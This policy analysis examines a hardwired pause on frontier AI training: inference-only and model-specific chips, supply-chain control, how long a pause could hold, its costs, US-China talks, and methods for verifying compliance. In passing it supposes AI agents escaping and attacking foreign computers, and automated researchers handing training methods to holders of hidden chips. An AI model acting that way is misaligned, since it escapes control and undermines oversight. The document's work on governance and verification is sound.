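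As a rule of thumb, running a model takes 2 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training adds a backward calculation, which takes another 4, so it needs about three times as much arithmetic per token. Training also needs more memory, because the chip must keep each layer's results until the backward calculation reaches that layer.

Most of the backward calculation consists of the same kind of multiplication as inference, so a designer cannot block it simply by leaving out a type of arithmetic. There are several other options:

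- The chip could hold its weights in memory that is slow or impossible to rewrite.
- It could handle only coarse numbers, which are usually good enough for inference but round away the tiny adjustments that training makes.
- It could have fast connections to a few neighboring chips, enough to run a large model, but only slow connections to the thousands of others that a training run needs.
- It could run only models that carry a regulator's digital signature.

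Low-precision numbers and slow connections would make training expensive but not impossible, and developers keep finding ways to train with both. A signature check would block unapproved models unless someone stole the signing key or altered the chip. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends inspectors or tamper-proof cameras to stop people from modifying chips. Inference-only chips that depend on a signature check might need the same protection.

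### A chip that holds one model

The most extreme design builds an approved model's weights into the chip's circuits. An ordinary AI chip spends much of its time and energy fetching weights from memory. A model-specific chip avoids this because its wiring does the multiplication by each weight. Nobody can load a different model onto it, even with a stolen signing key.

Eichengreen and his co-authors write that such chips already exist but have limited commercial appeal, because developers replace their frontier models so often. Under a pause, a company could buy chips for an approved model without worrying that a better model would make them obsolete the next year.

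However, the design would make mistakes permanent. If users discovered that an approved model would help them attack a power grid, its developer could not retrain the copies already built into chips, but could add filters around the model or replace the chips. A designer could include a small writable memory for corrections, but someone could also use that memory to remove the model's safeguards.

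### Where governments could control production

The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Each machine travels in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to smuggle. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, finds similar concentration at other steps, although several of its figures come from a 2021 source:

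| Product or step | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML alone |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss, a German company, alone |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | Taiwan, 92% |
| AI chips | One company, about 86% |
| High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the AI chip | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Silicon wafers | Five companies, 90% |
| Chip design software | Three companies, 74% |

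Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a few places. China dominates rare earth refining, so each side could disrupt the other's production.

Controlling the machines would not be enough, because a factory can use the same equipment to make either kind of chip. The Mint article therefore says governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly. This is more practical than monitoring every data center, since few factories can make these chips.

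China has come closest to building a complete supply chain of its own, but Fithian thinks it is still far from having one. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, says in *Building the Pause Button* that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make AI chips without ASML's best machines, but that many of the chips are defective. The Institute for Progress put China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4 percent of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026.

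Chinese companies have gotten around past controls. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than three million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, for Chinese companies, sometimes in violation of American rules. Huawei also stockpiled components before controls on them took effect. Negotiations over a hardwired pause would give every country a reason to stockpile training-capable chips before the deadline.

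The supply chain may also become less concentrated. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, and VOA reports that some foreign data centers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to keep serving Chinese companies. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect Chinese AI developers to rely more on domestic chips, according to *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* in The Straits Times. *The Closing Window* recommends keeping chip production concentrated by selling manufacturing equipment only to countries that would probably accept inspections later. That would slow China's efforts to make its own chips, but restrictions on finished chips give it a stronger reason to try.

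Fithian thinks a country could hardly build a whole supply chain in secret if American and Chinese intelligence agencies were looking for one. He expects that if either country openly refused to pause, the others could slow it down a lot but would find it much harder to stop.

### Could the pause last ten years?

The Mint article says that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Many chips capable of training AI would already be in use when it began. Fithian argues that governments could find most of them, because chips are expensive and leave records when companies make them, sell them or deduct their cost from taxes. These records would help much less if a government were hiding its own chips. Eichengreen and his co-authors concede that the pause might fail without a sufficiently comprehensive count of existing chips.

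At first, a few thousand missing chips would matter little. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, at a site larger than Central Park. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. To go well beyond Astra, a cheater would need to use hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while convincing inspectors that it was using them for something else.

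The hardwired pause has an advantage over Plan A here. Gan points out that when compute keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. If compute doubles every six months, as he assumes, a cheater who secretly controls a fixed share of the world's chips quadruples its compute each year. Under the hardwired pause, the growth would be in inference-only chips, so the cheater's hidden stock of training-capable chips would stay the same or shrink as chips failed.

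However, a fixed stock becomes more useful as algorithms improve. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating inference, gives about the same threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that MIRI's researchers cite. Suppose a cheater wants a model that would take ten times Astra's compute with today's methods. To train it as quickly as OpenAI trained Astra, the cheater would now need about a million chips. MIRI's researchers believed that intelligence agencies could find a site with 10,000 chips but were unsure about 1,000. The number needed would fall to those levels after the following times:

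| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until 10,000 chips are enough | Until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 times | 11.4 years | 17 years |

At the present rate of efficiency gains, the pause would last four to six years before a cheater could hide the necessary chips. It could last ten years if efficiency doubled annually and agencies could find sites as small as 1,000 chips. If they could find only sites of 10,000 or more, efficiency would have to grow less than about 1.6-fold a year for the pause to last that long. A cheater could also use about a fifth as many chips by training for two years instead of five months.

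Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause because researchers would have far fewer chips for testing new methods at scale, though nobody knows how much more slowly. The scientific preserves could partly offset this slowdown, since open research there might produce better training methods that a cheater could copy. The article does not say how large the preserves would be or whether they would exclude such research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that governments may have to restrict progress in algorithms as well as access to chips.

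The article concedes that cheating could become easier to hide as training becomes more efficient. *Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post introducing a paper on ways to verify AI agreements, asks whether every policy has a breakdown point, a size below which governments can no longer control training runs. Better inspections could move that point, but the supply-chain controls would not affect chips a country had already hidden.

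### Progress that relies on inference

Inference-only chips could also help a cheater train. Reinforcement learning starts with a model attempting a task many times, which is inference. Suppose a model makes eight attempts of equal length and the developer trains it only on the best one. By the rule of thumb above, for each token of an attempt's length, the eight attempts take 8 × 2 = 16 FLOP per weight and the training takes 6, so almost three quarters of the arithmetic is inference. A cheater who ran the attempts on inference-only chips would need about a quarter as many hidden training-capable chips. At the present rate of efficiency gains, this would shorten the pause by a little over a year.

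The trick would work only on some chips, because the weights change after each round of reinforcement learning and the inference-only chips would have to run the updated model. A chip that merely made training inefficient would run it, but a chip with a signature check would not, and a model-specific chip could not load it. Even a model-specific chip could produce answers that someone could use to train another model. The article does not discuss reinforcement learning, but Holliday suggests that the chips could run only approved models, which would prevent the more direct method of running the updated model on them.

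Existing models could also become more capable during a pause on training. Models often give better answers when they use more compute on each question, and *Beyond Training* calls techniques of this kind the dominant way to produce new frontier capabilities. A hardwired pause would make this compute cheaper and more plentiful. Regulators would therefore have to test an approved model with much more compute than its users have today.

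Cheap inference could speed up AI research too. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* explains that automated researchers need inference to develop ideas and training compute to test them. More inference would let more of these systems work at the same time. Holliday says that no one, human or AI, could train a new model on inference-only chips, so the systems could not use them to build their own successors. They could still look for more efficient training methods and give the most promising ones to someone with hidden chips. If they succeeded often, progress in training efficiency might not slow down during the pause after all.

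### What the pause would cost

The article responds to the economic objection by arguing that countries would keep the benefits of inference. It accepts that AI would advance more slowly, which is the plan's purpose, but does not estimate the cost. Fithian and Holliday also argued in the Nautilus interview that a pause would not crash the American economy.

Investors who had paid for better models and owners of training-capable chips would probably bear most of the cost. Owners replace their chips every few years anyway, so a gradual phase-out would cost them much less than a sudden one. Nvidia and its competitors could sell inference-only chips but would have to redesign their products.

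Businesses that build applications on existing models would lose less at first. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, said in The Straits Times' report that very few such businesses train their own models, and that those that do can manage without the most advanced chips. He was describing the effect of American restrictions on Chinese companies, which can still adopt new models as they appear. During a ten-year pause, there would be no new frontier models to adopt.

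Some of this downside comes from stopping all frontier training. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against relying mainly on methods that check whether chips are doing only inference. Checking that a training run stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue. If governments neglected methods for checking training, they might have to choose between banning frontier training and allowing it without reliable checks.

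The companies whose models won approval could benefit from the pause, because no newcomer could train a better model. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. Model-specific chips would strengthen their position, because customers would have to buy new hardware to switch to another company's model.

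## The case against binding limits

Even if both powers kept to a pause, it would postpone the benefits of better AI and could leave a few companies or governments in control of the technology. Opponents also argue that the danger is too uncertain to justify a pause when narrower rules are available, and that the lead may pass to less careful developers. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses most of these drawbacks in an essay on restraining AI development. He supports efforts at restraint but thinks their advocates should admit the possible downsides.

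### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could cure disease and aging, each year of delay would mean deaths it could have prevented. President Trump makes the economic version of this argument. In November 2026 he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that AI was "unleashing extraordinary prosperity and growth", according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. A pause would delay only the gains that require models more capable than today's.

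Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise end all deaths. Waiting a year then loses 48 million lives on average. That is 80 percent of the 60 million people who die each year, because in the other 20 percent of cases superintelligence would have killed them anyway. Each percentage point that the delay takes off the risk saves about 80 million lives. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.6 points, from 20 percent to below 19.4.

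That test seems easy to pass, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for a shorter delay. In Carlsmith's summary, Bostrom considers only people alive today and finds that they should usually want a short slowdown once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. It might last a few years, but not a decade. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which gives an annual risk of death of 2.5 percent. Carlsmith thinks that figure is too high and uses the world's actual death rate of 0.75 percent.

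For Bostrom, the length of the delay depends mainly on how fast the danger falls. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and each year of safety research removes a fixed share of what remains. Another year of waiting is worthwhile until the next reduction becomes too small to make up for that year's other risks. The best delay would then be:

| Yearly risk that safe superintelligence would end | Research removes a quarter of the remaining danger each year | Research removes a twentieth each year |
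|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 3 years | No delay |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith's death rate) | 7 years | 9 years |
| 0.1% (other existential catastrophes) | 14 years | 46 years |

The bottom row counts only the risk to humanity's survival, not individual deaths. Carlsmith puts the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity's future at about 0.1 percent. People who care greatly about future generations should use a figure close to this one, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a delay of a few years would do them little harm.

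Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the danger, so the choice of column is a guess. The other assumptions are also disputable. If superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, the reduction needed to justify the first year would fall from 0.6 points to 0.3. Less capable AI tools might cure some diseases during the pause, which would further reduce the deaths caused by waiting. But AI could make engineered pandemics more likely in the meantime, and a safe superintelligence might have protected people from them.

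Carlsmith concludes that a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile in a world that could start and stop it rationally. But he argues against supporters of a pause who would accept one even if the danger were 1 percent or lower. If the danger were 1 percent and the annual death rate 0.75 percent, a year's delay would have to remove about three quarters of the danger to be worthwhile for people alive today. He similarly objects to restarting only after a formal proof of safety or a near-total consensus, because people would keep dying of other causes while researchers tried to eliminate the last fraction of a percent of danger.

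### Who would gain power

Regulation tends to favor large companies. A safety case that cost $20 million would hardly affect a company with tens of billions in revenue, but it would take a fifth of a start-up's $100 million budget. Regulators also need experts, and most experts on frontier models work for the companies that build them. Those companies could steer the rules toward requirements they already meet, which economists call regulatory capture. This is why critics say pacing would create a cartel.

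A compute threshold partly resolves this objection, since it exempts small developers, and a company that can afford a frontier training run can usually afford a safety case. The threshold would not help newcomers during a full pause, when nobody could train a model to challenge the leaders.

Carlsmith worries less about national regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers still compete. A government could likewise approve or stop AI projects without owning one. It could still abuse that power, for instance by targeting companies it disliked with letters like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline.

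Carlsmith's main worry about restraint between countries is that it could concentrate power. Suppose an American company asks an international body for permission to train its next model. To show that the model is safe, the company has to reveal its methods, which could then reach Beijing, as they could under MIRI's draft treaty. The countries could accept this and share all their research, as in Plan A, but the leading country would give up its advantage. They could instead merge their work into one international project, or a single dominant state could decide for everyone. Either arrangement would put the most powerful AI under one authority with no strong rival to check it.

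Limits on algorithms would add to that authority's power. Enforcing them strictly would require watching researchers closely, which Carlsmith finds much more frightening than controls on chips.

But he notes that an unrestrained race could also concentrate power in the company or government that won it. A slowdown would give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. An agreement could divide oversight among independent bodies, require them to publish their decisions, and expire unless members renewed it. These safeguards would work best if the agreement had several powerful members. If one state enforced the limits through military dominance, nobody could make it give up its authority when the agreement expired.

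### Would liability or targeted rules be enough?

Many opponents consider the evidence of catastrophic risk too weak to justify stopping an industry. They would instead make developers pay for the harm they cause and regulate particular dangers. Trump's remarks at APEC fit this view. He called AI "almost completely good" but said people must manage its "bad elements" carefully.

Liability has the advantage that nobody has to forecast the danger. Developers, who know their own systems best, pay nothing if AI turns out to be safe, and the careless ones pay most if it does not. Liability is well suited to cases like the July attack on Hugging Face, where both the victim and the developer are known.

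Liability works less well for larger harms. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion in damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so its owners would have too little reason to prevent the rest. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could pay. Courts could award extra damages for small accidents that nearly became large ones, which would make companies consider the larger danger earlier. But nobody could enforce liability for extinction itself, because no one would be left to sue.

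Targeted rules deal with known routes to harm. For example, governments could require companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, or require power companies to fix security flaws. Such rules are useful even if superintelligence never arrives, and they cost little compared with a pause. But they cover only the routes regulators have thought of, and a highly capable system might find others.

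Anthony Aguirre's 2025 proposal, which Carlsmith discusses, would instead target the design of AI systems. Developers would give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and build "tool AI" that lacks at least one of them. Aguirre hopes such tools could provide many of the same benefits, but Carlsmith suspects people would lose more than Aguirre expects. The proposal would still require a binding limit on frontier development, though a narrower one than a general pause.

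Carlsmith asks people who dismiss the danger altogether what they would support if they changed their minds, but he does not try to convince them. He is harsher toward opponents who accept that humanity might survive only by slowing down and still reject any slowdown. If survival does require one, he says, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". This is a strong reply to anyone who would never accept restraint, but it is weaker against an opponent who would accept restraint after seeing better evidence, since it does not show how likely it is that survival requires a slowdown.

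### Losing the lead to less careful developers

Carlsmith describes two countries that could build superintelligence. A country faces a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds it first, a 60 percent chance if its rival does, and perhaps 10 percent if both slow down. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down alone adds 10 percentage points to the risk and lets the rival shape the world if humanity survives. If the rival will also slow down, racing adds 40 points.

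The objection is therefore much stronger against slowing down alone than against an agreement that both sides would keep. It also depends on the leader being more careful. If both countries' projects carried a 60 percent risk, the leader could slow down without making extinction more likely, though it would still lose political influence.

That influence matters a lot to many opponents of pacing and to some supporters. Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to a June article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).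 Carlsmith thinks an authoritarian state that controlled advanced AI might achieve permanent military and economic dominance, and that the AI safety debate has been too reluctant to admit the trade-off between slowing development and preventing that outcome. How soon a slowdown would expose the United States to that risk depends partly on how much China relies on American progress.

An agreement could also let others, including countries and groups outside it, catch up as algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites a rate of improvement close to the threefold yearly gain that MIRI's researchers use. At the rate he cites, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would in about four and a half. He expects slower progress during a pause but is still much more confident that countries could restrain development for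 a few years than for decades.

### Preparing for a pause while opposing one

Some people who oppose a pause today want governments to prepare for one. The Institute for Progress takes a similar position on pacing. Carlsmith calls this preparation "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is strong even while the need for a pause is uncertain.

The two positions are consistent because preparation is much less burdensome than a pause and lets governments wait for evidence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a pause will prove necessary. A necessary pause gains 100, an unnecessary one loses 20, and preparation loses 2. Pausing now is worth 10 − 18 = −8 on average. Preparing, and then pausing only if the evidence shows it is necessary, is worth 10 − 2 = 8. A person who accepts these numbers should oppose a pause now and fund the preparation.

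But the evidence must arrive in time. If it did so in only half the cases where a pause was necessary, preparation would be worth 3, and if it did so in fewer than one in five, preparation would not be worthwhile. Opponents who fear concentrated power may also see the ability to stop training as a danger, since a government could misuse it. They have more reason to accept research on monitoring chips than a permanent agency with the power to shut down data centers.

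### Where Washington and Beijing stand

By December 2026, neither the US nor China had announced a limit on how fast its companies could develop AI. The two governments had begun to discuss the risks at a summit in Beijing in May. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that they planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent said at the time, "What we don't want to do is stifle innovation."

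In September, Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's Foreign Ministry, asked about Amodei's essay, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had asked for both a global slowdown and continued restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Beijing rejected this combination as an attempt to hold China back, so it is unclear how it would respond to a slowdown that treated both countries equally. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's computing power.

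Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Yonhap, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Despite its name, the dialogue covers AI in general.

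Bessent described the dialogue in a November 10 speech, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Bessent announced no restriction on development, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says the dialogue carries no commitment to slow down.

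Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. That day Trump told the summit, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no new agreement on AI. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA reports that no written statement included this.

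The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in that article, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

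Shared tests and warnings would be compatible with that aim. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, the incident channel could help Washington explain that the attack was an accident, without requiring the company to stop training. After meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

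## Whether compliance can be verified

An incident channel relies on each government to report its own accidents, but a limit on training would need checks that work even when a government lies. According to MIRI, governments checking such a limit should know where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. A ban on research, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, also raises the question of what researchers can achieve with only a few chips.

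### How small a hidden site could be

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so a realistic rate is 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins, takes about 29,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day).

| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
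|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

At the lower rate, breaking the ban in three months would take about 320 chips, up from the earlier estimate of 130 chips running at the full 10¹⁵ operations a second.

A site with 1,000 chips fits in a large room. With eight chips in a server and four servers in a rack, it needs about 30 racks. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, the site draws 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,200 American homes and less than many factories. Scher and colleagues are confident only that intelligence agencies could find sites about ten times as large, so a cheater might break the 10²⁴ limit within a month without anyone noticing the site.

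If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, a cheater who wanted to finish within a year would need about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, which is close to a size agencies could probably find. The higher limit is much easier to verify, but it allows runs 100 times as large. Its advantage would also gradually disappear as training became more efficient, and inspectors would again have to look for small sites.

### Finding the chips

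The most reliable chip records begin at the factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. If a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, inspectors who ask to see 300 at random have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If the country moved only 1,000, they would need to check about 3,000 to have the same chance.

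Sampling cannot reveal chips that nobody registered, and many existing chips changed hands before any register existed. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, or 15,000 out of every million. Those 15,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days.

Governments would therefore have to search for hidden sites as well. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups ten methods by what they require. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, others need its permission, and the rest depend on rules about the hardware.

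Satellites can photograph construction and cooling equipment without permission, and infrared images can show waste heat. However, a government could hide a data center underground, underwater or inside an ordinary factory. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, though they note that hiding a site involves more contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

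Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, that electricity records could also expose an undeclared data center. But a government may refuse to share detailed maps of its power grid because they would help an enemy plan an attack, and a hidden site could have its own generators. A cheater could also divide a training run among many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become practical with little loss of efficiency, so they want their checks to work for small data centers too.

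Inspectors need to get inside sites that look suspicious. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets them visit any facility in a member country at short notice, and the country has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no member has ever used this power. Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could block such a visit.

Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers may find sites that leave no visible sign. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, not counting many of the people who build and maintain data centers. If each of 100 people in a secret project had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it each year, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be 33 percent. A state would choose loyal people and watch them, so the real chances would be lower.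 Rewards might make reporting more likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data center still have to learn what it computes. Today's chips can both run finished models and train new ones, and chips that could only run them would make the task easier. Power readings can show roughly how much computing took place. Harack and colleagues say that detailed readings do not yet reliably show what kind of work it was, even when the operator does not try to hide it.

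They propose a scheme that would let a company prove what its chips did without showing the work to a rival. Suppose that the United States wants to confirm that a Chinese company has kept to a limit on training:

1. Engineers from both countries inspect the company's data center, record which machines it contains and how they connect, and install sensors and seals that reveal tampering. They also monitor every connection to the outside, so that no data can enter or leave unnoticed.
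2. While the chips work, verification hardware calculates short codes from the data they process and sends the codes to the Americans. Each code acts like a fingerprint. It does not reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different code. The company keeps the full record.
3. The company later sends the record, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center that both countries helped to build and secure. Computers there recalculate the codes. If they match, the record is genuine.
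4. The neutral data center runs the Americans' tests on the record. The Americans cannot see the record, and the company cannot see the secret parts of the tests.
5. Both countries receive the results, and the neutral data center deletes the record.

If the company replaced the record of an illegal training run with a record of customers' conversations, the codes would not match. Leaving the run out would also expose the company, because the Americans would have codes with no matching record.

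The hardware in the second step could take two forms. Some chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which shields a program and its data from the chip's operator and can certify which program ran. Alternatively, dedicated devices on the network could produce the codes from the data that passes through them. A data center could use both, so a cheater would have to defeat two separate systems.

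The scheme has gaps. Chips working together exchange far too much data for network devices to cover all of it, so they would probably monitor only what enters and leaves each group of chips. The neutral data center also could not fully check work that relied on the internet, and many AI agents constantly search the web or use other outside tools. The center would hold secrets from several countries' companies, making it a valuable target. Harack and colleagues write that experts do not believe any civilian AI data center could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking skills.

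### Six layers and the weakest link

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization RAND, divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a company did the work it declared, that this work was legal, that its known data centers did nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. A cheater will exploit the task that inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations in the first three tasks but only 30 percent of hidden data centers, the cheater will build a hidden data center and have a 70 percent chance of not being caught.

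The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

- Security features inside AI chips record what the chips run.
- Network taps copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors measure power use or heat, while separate trusted chips repeat random parts of the declared work to see whether they get the same results.
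- Whistleblower programs encourage employees to report violations.
- Inspectors interview employees.
- National intelligence agencies look for violations on their own.

If each layer independently caught 40 percent of violations, all six together would catch about 95 percent. But the layers are not fully independent, because a state that used only loyal employees would weaken both the whistleblower program and the interviews.

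The RAND group has less confidence in security features inside chips than the Oxford scheme requires. It notes that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Designers usually cannot repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The RAND group would rely more on employees at first, since interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology. Harack and colleagues consider employees too unreliable to be the only basis for verifying an agreement. Miles Brundage helped write both studies, so any agreement between them is not entirely independent evidence.

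Sensors also leave a margin of error. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 100 days and inspectors can account for their work to within 5 percent. Up to 50,000 chip-days could go unexplained, enough for a run of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a limit of 10²⁶, the same error would be harmless, because the whole data center could not reach the limit in that time.

Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, so MIRI's ban starts below the scale these layers are meant to cover.

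### What exists and what remains to be built

The two groups described the state of the technology in 2025:

| Part | State | Time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, whistleblower programs, intelligence | In use in other fields | Little preparation |
| Confidential computing | On sale in recent Nvidia chips, but probably not secure against a state | Available now |
| Certificates from a chip showing how it produced a model | Limited prototype | No estimate |
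| New security features inside chips | Research | Several years, including the time to replace old chips |
| Network taps and other add-on devices | Research and early designs | Several months at best |
| Sensors | Power meters exist, but methods for interpreting the readings are incomplete | No estimate |
| Neutral data center | Proposal | No separate estimate |
| Complete system | Does not exist | A few years of serious effort |

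The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to test a model without exposing private data, in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Those partners were willing, but verification under a treaty would have to work even if a government tried to cheat.

Harack and colleagues, who gave the estimate of several months for add-on devices, also say that the cost and time of installing them at scale are uncertain. Precise monitoring might require a device for every chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions of them. The strongest network taps would also require chip companies to redesign the equipment that connects their chips.

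Progress on verification depends on how much governments and companies invest, and early funding was small. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of verification devices, about the price of 140 H100s. In June 2026, Scher wrote that methods for checking how chips are used still needed significant research and development.

### Research that needs few chips

Scher cites a study of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

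A ban on research could still slow progress. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need many more chips to find out which are worth using. Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. He guesses that a legal ban would cut their total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, although he calls this figure speculative.

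Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a ban. Inspectors could interview researchers, as they can interview employees under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But they could not interview researchers they didn't know about, and they might believe a good liar. The CIA requires its employees to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these tests are reliable. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country could oversee an interview to prevent misconduct. But if that government was running a secret project, the researcher would probably be too frightened to reveal it.

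Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek might have to accept much closer monitoring. Inspectors could install software on employees' work devices, station auditors in the offices, and make researchers work in secure rooms without their phones. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Monitoring AI companies this way would catch an employee who did forbidden research on a company computer, but not one who did it at home, and it would miss any group that had never declared itself.

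Whistleblowers could expose a secret project that inspectors did not know about. They are less likely to expose a lone academic or a small team whose members trust one another. As AI systems do more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people who might report it. Scher considers hidden data centers the hardest problem because a project with capable enough AI systems would need only chips.

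Inspectors could make secret discoveries less useful by reviewing the code for training runs at known data centers. If a company found a better algorithm on eight hidden chips and then used it in a large monitored run, inspectors could ask where it came from. A company that used the algorithm at a large hidden site instead would avoid this check.

### The conflict between transparency and security

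Inspections such as those under MIRI's draft treaty could reveal a company's training methods to a rival country. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

The neutral data center would reduce the conflict by releasing only test results. Each "pass" or "fail" contains one bit, so a million results amount to 125 kilobytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, so nobody could steal the weights this way. But a research secret can be much smaller. If a test checked whether a company used a particular training method, a single result could reveal the secret. The company could ask to review the tests in advance, but it could then prepare its records to pass them.

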